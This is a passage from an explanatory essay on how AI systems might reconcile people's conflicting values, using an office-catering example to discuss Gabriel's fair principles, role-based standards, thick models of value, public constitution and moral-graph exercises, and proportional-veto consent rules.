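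Choosing in proportion also means that nobody can gain by lying. If the caterer picks one worker at random and orders her favourite, a worker's answer matters only when she is the one picked. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a similar result for AI systems when people's utilities are weighted sums of known features. They also show how to maximise total welfare while limiting how much any person or group may lose, and apply their rules to real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. A limit on losses would protect a minority better than a random choice does, but somebody has to decide how large a loss to allow and what starting point to measure it from.

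The office could take turns when choosing its weekly snacks. If 60% of the workers want menu A and 40% want menu B, the caterer could deliver A in 31 weeks of the year and B in the other 21. Taking turns wouldn't work for a decision the office makes only once, such as whether to move to another city. A lottery weighted by support would still give a 40% minority a 40% chance of getting its way, but the losing side would have to live with the result for years.

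## Seeking principles that people who disagree can accept

The office could look for rules that all the workers accept instead of combining their preferences. The workers may never agree on how much taste matters compared with health, but they might all accept that the caterer must list every ingredient, always include something each person can eat, and let each team choose the menu in turn.

People who disagree could accept the list of ingredients for different reasons. A worker with a nut allergy wants to stay safe, a Muslim colleague wants to avoid pork gelatine, and the manager wants to avoid a lawsuit. None of them has to give up a preference or put a number on it. This is still construction, but it produces a set of rules instead of a utility function.

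### Fair principles instead of the true moral theory

Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that AI designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs would consider fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory and program it into machines.

Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, doubts that any theory we have now is the whole truth about morality. At least in Western philosophy, each main theory either implies things that seem clearly wrong in some cases or leaves many cases undecided.

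Even someone who found the true theory would still have to convince everyone else. The political philosopher John Rawls thought that reasonable people will keep disagreeing about how to live, and that evidence and argument alone are unlikely to settle their disagreements. A company that built one theory into a powerful AI system would therefore be imposing it on people who could reasonably reject it. Gabriel warns that this could become a form of domination.

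Gabriel's argument is compatible with the existence of moral facts. He points out that an AI system would in practice follow somebody's beliefs about value, whether or not those beliefs match any facts. But Wei Dai's worry about Armstrong's proposal applies here too, since a principle that everyone considers fair could still be badly wrong. Gabriel accepts this, and thinks it would be a mistake to tie AI too closely to present-day morality, because people in the past approved of serious injustices.

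The search for fair principles isn't morally neutral either. It assumes that people are free and equal, which someone who thinks priests or experts should rule may reject. Gabriel could reply that every procedure needs some starting assumption, and that this one imposes less on people than a complete moral theory would. That seems right, but it is a moral argument and won't persuade everyone.

### Consensus, ignorance and voting

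Gabriel considers three ways to find fair principles. One is to look for what Rawls called an *overlapping consensus*, in which people support the same principles for different reasons. Gabriel thinks human rights are a promising candidate for a worldwide consensus. Some people support them because they believe life is sacred, and others because rights have a good record of preventing harm. Philosophers have found arguments for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

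The principles with the most support tend to give the least guidance. Almost everyone agrees that an AI system shouldn't help to torture people, but that principle doesn't help a system decide which patient gets the last hospital bed. A right to health care would be more useful there, but Gabriel notes that rights to goods and services have much less support than rights against being harmed.

People can also agree on a word without agreeing on what it means. Gabriel cites a 2019 analysis in which Anna Jobin and colleagues found that 84 documents on AI ethics were converging on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But one person may think fairness only forbids biased decisions, while another thinks it also requires sharing the profits. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and few came from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia,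 so the convergence is weak evidence of a worldwide consensus.

Another way is to ask what people would choose behind a *veil of ignorance*. In this thought experiment by Rawls, people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society, so they can't favour themselves. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe, would rule out actions that benefit nobody, and would probably want opportunities for human control. More tentatively, he suggests they might require AI to do the most for the worst-off people.

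He is right to be tentative, because the veil doesn't determine how much risk people should take. Suppose one menu gives nine workers a utility of 10 and the tenth worker 0, while another gives all ten workers 6. Harsanyi argued that everyone's utility should have equal weight, using a similar thought experiment in which a person has an equal chance of being anyone. That person would choose the first menu, because its average utility is 9. Someone more worried about being the tenth worker would choose the second. Neither knows which worker she will be, so the choice depends on how the designer of the thought experiment lets her think about risk.

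Finally, people could vote. Gabriel is sceptical of adding up preferences, partly because the sum ignores how fairly the benefits are distributed. He is more hopeful about letting people discuss and vote on the basic principles, a kind of constitution for AI, while designers work out the details. He thinks people's actual endorsement can make a principle binding in a way that justification alone can't. Endorsement matters most for systems that make decisions for a whole country or the world. He admits that someone would first have to choose the voting method and decide who may vote, which raises the boundary problem again.

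One could combine the three methods. For example, drafters could use the veil to remove proposals that favour themselves, check whether people from different traditions accept the rest, and then hold a vote.

### Standards for each job

People may find it easier to agree on principles for one kind of system than for all of AI. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose giving each system standards that suit its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, for instance, and an AI assistant should do what a good assistant would do.

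They point out that companies already train AI systems in roughly this way. A rater usually judges which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which one she would enjoy most. Someone who likes cruel jokes can still recognise that one is harmful. On this view, her ratings are evidence about a standard, and calling the result a model of her preferences is misleading.

The role of an assistant also offers a way to handle the woman's snack orders. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a good assistant admits when it doesn't know which option is better for her, helps her make an informed choice, and leaves the choice to her. It lets her values change but doesn't manipulate her, and it may refuse to harm other people on her behalf. The assistant could remind her at four o'clock that she chose fruit that morning, then order whatever she wants. It wouldn't need to know whether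 to multiply the weight of taste by 0.7 or 0.9. Even so, somebody has to decide whether it should remind her, and a reminder could change her order.

When a system affects many people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want those people to negotiate its standards. They give several reasons not to build one system that maximises everyone's combined preferences:

- It would need an impossible amount of information and computation, much like a central planner who tried to run a whole economy.
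- No company or government that could realistically build it has an incentive to make it impartial, and whoever controlled it would have enormous power.
- People are more likely to agree on a limited set of rules than on a scale for comparing everyone's gains and losses.

The point about agreement seems the most convincing. Workers can easily agree that the caterer must leave out the nuts, even if they could never agree on how many good cakes make up for one allergic reaction.

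Negotiated standards can also give some people more influence than others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders could veto a chatbot that copies published stories, even if most users might like it. Similarly, designers deciding whether a phrase is harmful could give most weight to the people it targets, since they suffer the harm and often know more about it.

If people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that designers could use the standards people *would* agree on if they negotiated. If a system hardly affects outsiders, each group can have its own, just as the accountants and the cleaners could use different caterers. Where a system could do serious harm to others, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that people will at least negotiate minimum safety rules, since everyone would lose from a conflict.

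Separate systems are a good answer when possible. Negotiation is less reassuring, because it favours whoever can more easily walk away. If the agency workers' breaks are too short for them to buy food elsewhere, they may accept almost any menu. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore lean towards a stricter test from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, which requires designers to be able to justify a standard to each person on grounds nobody can reasonably reject. This would protect the agency workers better, but someone would have to judge which objections are reasonable.

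### Recording the reasons behind preferences

People may find it easier to agree if they know why they disagree. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects that a utility function omits the reasons for people's preferences. The same function may describe a woman who orders cake because she enjoys sharing it with a friend and one who can't stop eating sugar. A utility function also makes a dispute about free speech look like a difference in taste, although each side has reasons that the other could answer.

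Writing principles in plain language brings back some of the reasons, but often leaves it unclear what to do. Suppose a developer instructs an AI system to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The system could be helpful by providing the answers, by refusing so that she learns more, or by explaining the ideas and letting her work out the answers.

Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*, which are structured records of what people care about, including how their values support each other and what justifies them. They compare such a model to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences without determining what they talk about. For example, something might count as a value in the model only if it is part of living well and not merely a means to something else. Friendship would count, but acquiring wealth wouldn't. If a user said she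 wanted to live healthily, an assistant using such a model might find out that she wants to enjoy being active, instead of only trying to improve her blood test results.

Such a record can reveal options that a ranking would hide. Suppose the accountants want cake because it brings people together, while the cleaners want fruit because they need a quick snack between shifts. The office could put out fruit every day and have cake together on Fridays. Edelman and colleagues also describe cases where a broader value explains when each of two conflicting values should come first. For instance, respect for a listener may explain when to be honest and when to be tactful.

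However, the model's designers decide more than the comparison with grammar suggests. If a woman wants to be rich for its own sake, the model leaves out something she cares about. The designers also have to separate values from slogans, habits and social pressure. These decisions rest on normative assumptions, like those economists make when they decide which choices are mistakes. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations.

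### Trade-offs that remain

Each of these alternatives gives up part of the complete ranking that a utility function provides. Widely accepted principles leave many choices open, standards for different roles may conflict, and a record of people's reasons doesn't determine which reason should take priority.

Supporters of utility functions can reply that any system that acts makes trade-offs anyway. Suppose a medical chatbot answers a question only if the probability of seriously harming the user is below 1 in 1,000. At exactly that probability, its designers treat answering and refusing as equally good:

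0.001 × harm = 0.999 × benefit

They have therefore decided, perhaps without noticing, that one serious harm is as bad as 999 helpful answers are good. If the same company's legal chatbot uses a limit of 1 in 10,000, the figure is 9,999. If the harms and benefits are equally large in both cases, the company could help more people without causing more harm by making the medical limit a little stricter and the legal one a little looser. A single utility function would have prevented this inconsistency.

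Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deny that a rational agent has to be consistent across everything it does. The company might also have good reasons for different limits, for example if people who ask medical questions understand the risks better. But the reply is right that the trade-offs don't disappear. Designers would be wise to calculate what their rules imply and show the result to the people who are supposed to accept them. That doesn't require a complete utility function, because someone can decide whether 999 is acceptable for medical questions without knowing how many concerts are worth one hospital bed.

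### Asking the public

Several groups have tried to find acceptable principles by asking people. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited members of the public to draft a *constitution*, meaning a list of principles for training an AI system. In 2024 Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman published the *moral graph*, a map of which values people consider wiser in particular situations. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests of an AI mediator the same year. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey about the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

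| Exercise | Participants | What they did | Output | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective constitution | About 1,000 Americans | Voted on short statements and added their own | Principles used to train a model | Less social bias on a standard test than a model trained on Anthropic's own principles, with similar general ability |
| Moral graph | About 500 Americans | Discussed hard cases with a chatbot, then compared values | A map of values for each situation | 89% agreed that the process and the output were fair |
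| AI mediator | More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom | Wrote opinions and criticised a draft group statement | A revised group statement | People preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards |
| Model Spec survey | More than 1,000 people worldwide | Gave their views on how models should behave | Changes to the Model Spec | Participants largely agreed with the existing document |

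The collective constitution went furthest, because researchers trained a model on the result. Participants contributed more than a thousand statements, and the researchers kept those with broad support across two groups that tended to vote differently. About half the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution, but the public version placed more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

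Participants disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good above individual liberty or the reverse, so the constitution includes neither principle. Leaving both out is fair to the two groups, but the model will still face conflicts between liberty and the common good. Its other principles and the rest of its training then determine how it resolves those conflicts, and nobody voted on the result. Edelman and colleagues also complain that some statements people did support, such as that the AI should be fun, are too vague to apply.

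In one of the cases for the moral graph, participants considered how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is thinking about having an abortion. A chatbot interviewed them about what they would pay attention to when advising her. Some who at first wanted to tell her that the Bible forbids abortion went on to talk about helping her consult mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation, and an algorithm used their judgements to find the values the group considered wisest.

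This reduced the disagreement largely by changing the question from what the girl should do to how to talk to her. That is reasonable for a chatbot, because its job is to talk to her. But a participant who thinks that abortion is murder might feel that the new question left out the most important thing. The 89% also measures what people thought of the process and the values it selected. Using those values to choose a chatbot's replies would be a further step.

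In Tessler's study, an AI mediator read the opinions of a small group, drafted several statements, and predicted how each member would rank them. The group then criticised the leading draft, and the AI revised it. People preferred its statements to those of human mediators, which is impressive, but a statement can win support by being vague. A useful further test would be to give people who endorsed the same statement a new case and see whether they apply it the same way.

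When OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec in February 2025, it said that it had been running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI still decides which of the public's suggestions to adopt. After the larger survey that August, it changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. According to the Longterm Wiki, it postponed other proposals and set some aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists this kind of public input among the company's investments, alongside learning from users and from releasing its models.

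In all these exercises, whoever writes the options can influence the result. OpenAI compared people's views with a document it had already written, and the AI mediator chose which drafts a group would see. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long conversation with an AI system, it is hard to tell what a person would have said on her own from suggestions she merely accepted. The warning applies to the moral graph's interviews too. Organisers could measure this influence by having two teams independently prepare the questions and drafts, then checking whether similar groups reach similar conclusions.

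### How many people have to accept

Even if people express their views freely, someone has to decide how much support is enough. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study this question mathematically in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* Each person ranks the options and marks the ones she finds acceptable. A rule then grants *collective consent* to all, some or none of the options. The paper gives three reasons to withhold consent from an option: too few people accept it, it disproportionately burdens a minority, or a clearly better option is available.

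Suppose ten workers are considering ten snacks, and seven of them accept a nut bar. It passes under majority rule. Dong and colleagues describe a rule that gives minorities veto power in proportion to their size. Under this rule, the other three workers can block the nut bar if they all find it unacceptable and all prefer the same eight snacks to it. They need eight because they make up 30% of the workers, so they must agree that more than 70% of the snacks are better.

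This protects minorities but can let through options that most people reject, if the objectors don't agree on what would be better. Dong and colleagues therefore propose a second version, which compares the number of objectors with the number of supporters. With three objectors and seven supporters, the ratio is 3/7, or about 43%, so the three now need to agree on only six better snacks. Once the objectors outnumber the supporters, they can always block the option.

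The researchers tested these rules on existing data, including 319 cases in which people ranked four AI replies to an ethical question and could flag any as unacceptable. In 50 of these cases, majority rule accepted a reply that a minority could have blocked under the proportional veto. In 52, the proportional veto accepted a reply that most people rejected. The second version avoided both problems.

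In 175 of the 319 cases, at least one reply was acceptable to everyone. Dong and colleagues think that when such an option exists, society should withhold consent from any option that somebody rejects. The 175 cases are encouraging for anyone seeking principles that people with different values can share, but flagging a reply was optional, so some of this unanimity may come from people who didn't bother to object. In nine surveys about real elections, no candidate was acceptable to everyone.

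Collective consent can also leave more than one option. If five snacks pass, the caterer still has to choose one, and the study leaves that choice to a later stage. Splitting the decision this way may work well, since people are likely to care more about avoiding unacceptable options than about which acceptable one they get.

### What acceptance shows

For two of their datasets, Dong and colleagues used the weights people gave to different considerations, such as the features of a patient who needs a kidney, to calculate which options those people would accept. Nobody asked the people whether they accepted each option. This is reasonable for testing a formula, but it would be a problem if a hospital used the same method and told its patients that they had consented.

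Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Even if a woman would have agreed to sell her bicycle for $100 yesterday, nobody may take it today and leave $100. At most, her hypothetical agreement is evidence that the price was fair. Similarly, the fact that people would choose a principle behind a veil of ignorance, or agree to it in a negotiation that never took place, can give them a good reason to accept it, but doesn't mean they have accepted it.

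Hypothetical agreement is still useful when nobody can ask people what they want. A doctor can treat an unconscious patient as the patient would probably have wanted, and an AI system may have to act before anyone could hold a vote. But once the patient wakes up, the doctor should ask her. Developers likewise have little excuse for predicting what people would accept when they could ask.

Actual acceptance can mislead too. The agency workers might accept a bad menu because they have no alternative, and people often agree to an app's terms without reading them. Acceptance is better evidence that a rule is fair if people understood it, could have refused it, and didn't get their opinion of it from the system that needed their approval.

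Requiring everyone to accept a rule gives each person the power to keep things as they are, even though it seems to be the safest option. If the office needs unanimous agreement to change the menu, one worker who likes the current menu can block any change, even if nobody ever agreed to that menu. So what happens when people fail to agree can matter as much as how many people must agree.

When support isn't unanimous, it matters who the dissenters are. The 11% who didn't agree that the moral graph was fair might have had many unrelated complaints. If most of them were religious, or had faced the same decision as the girl in the example, that 11% would be much more worrying.

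Support for a principle can also fade. Gabriel wants principles that people continue to endorse once they have seen them in practice, which a single vote can't show. The Cornell students had accepted many corrections to their choices, but some of their inconsistencies came back within weeks. Organisers could test support by asking the same people again after several months, when they have lived with the rule and heard the best arguments against it. In the office, the caterer could ask everyone about the menu rules in the spring, including those outvoted in the autumn, asking half in the morning and half at four o'clock.
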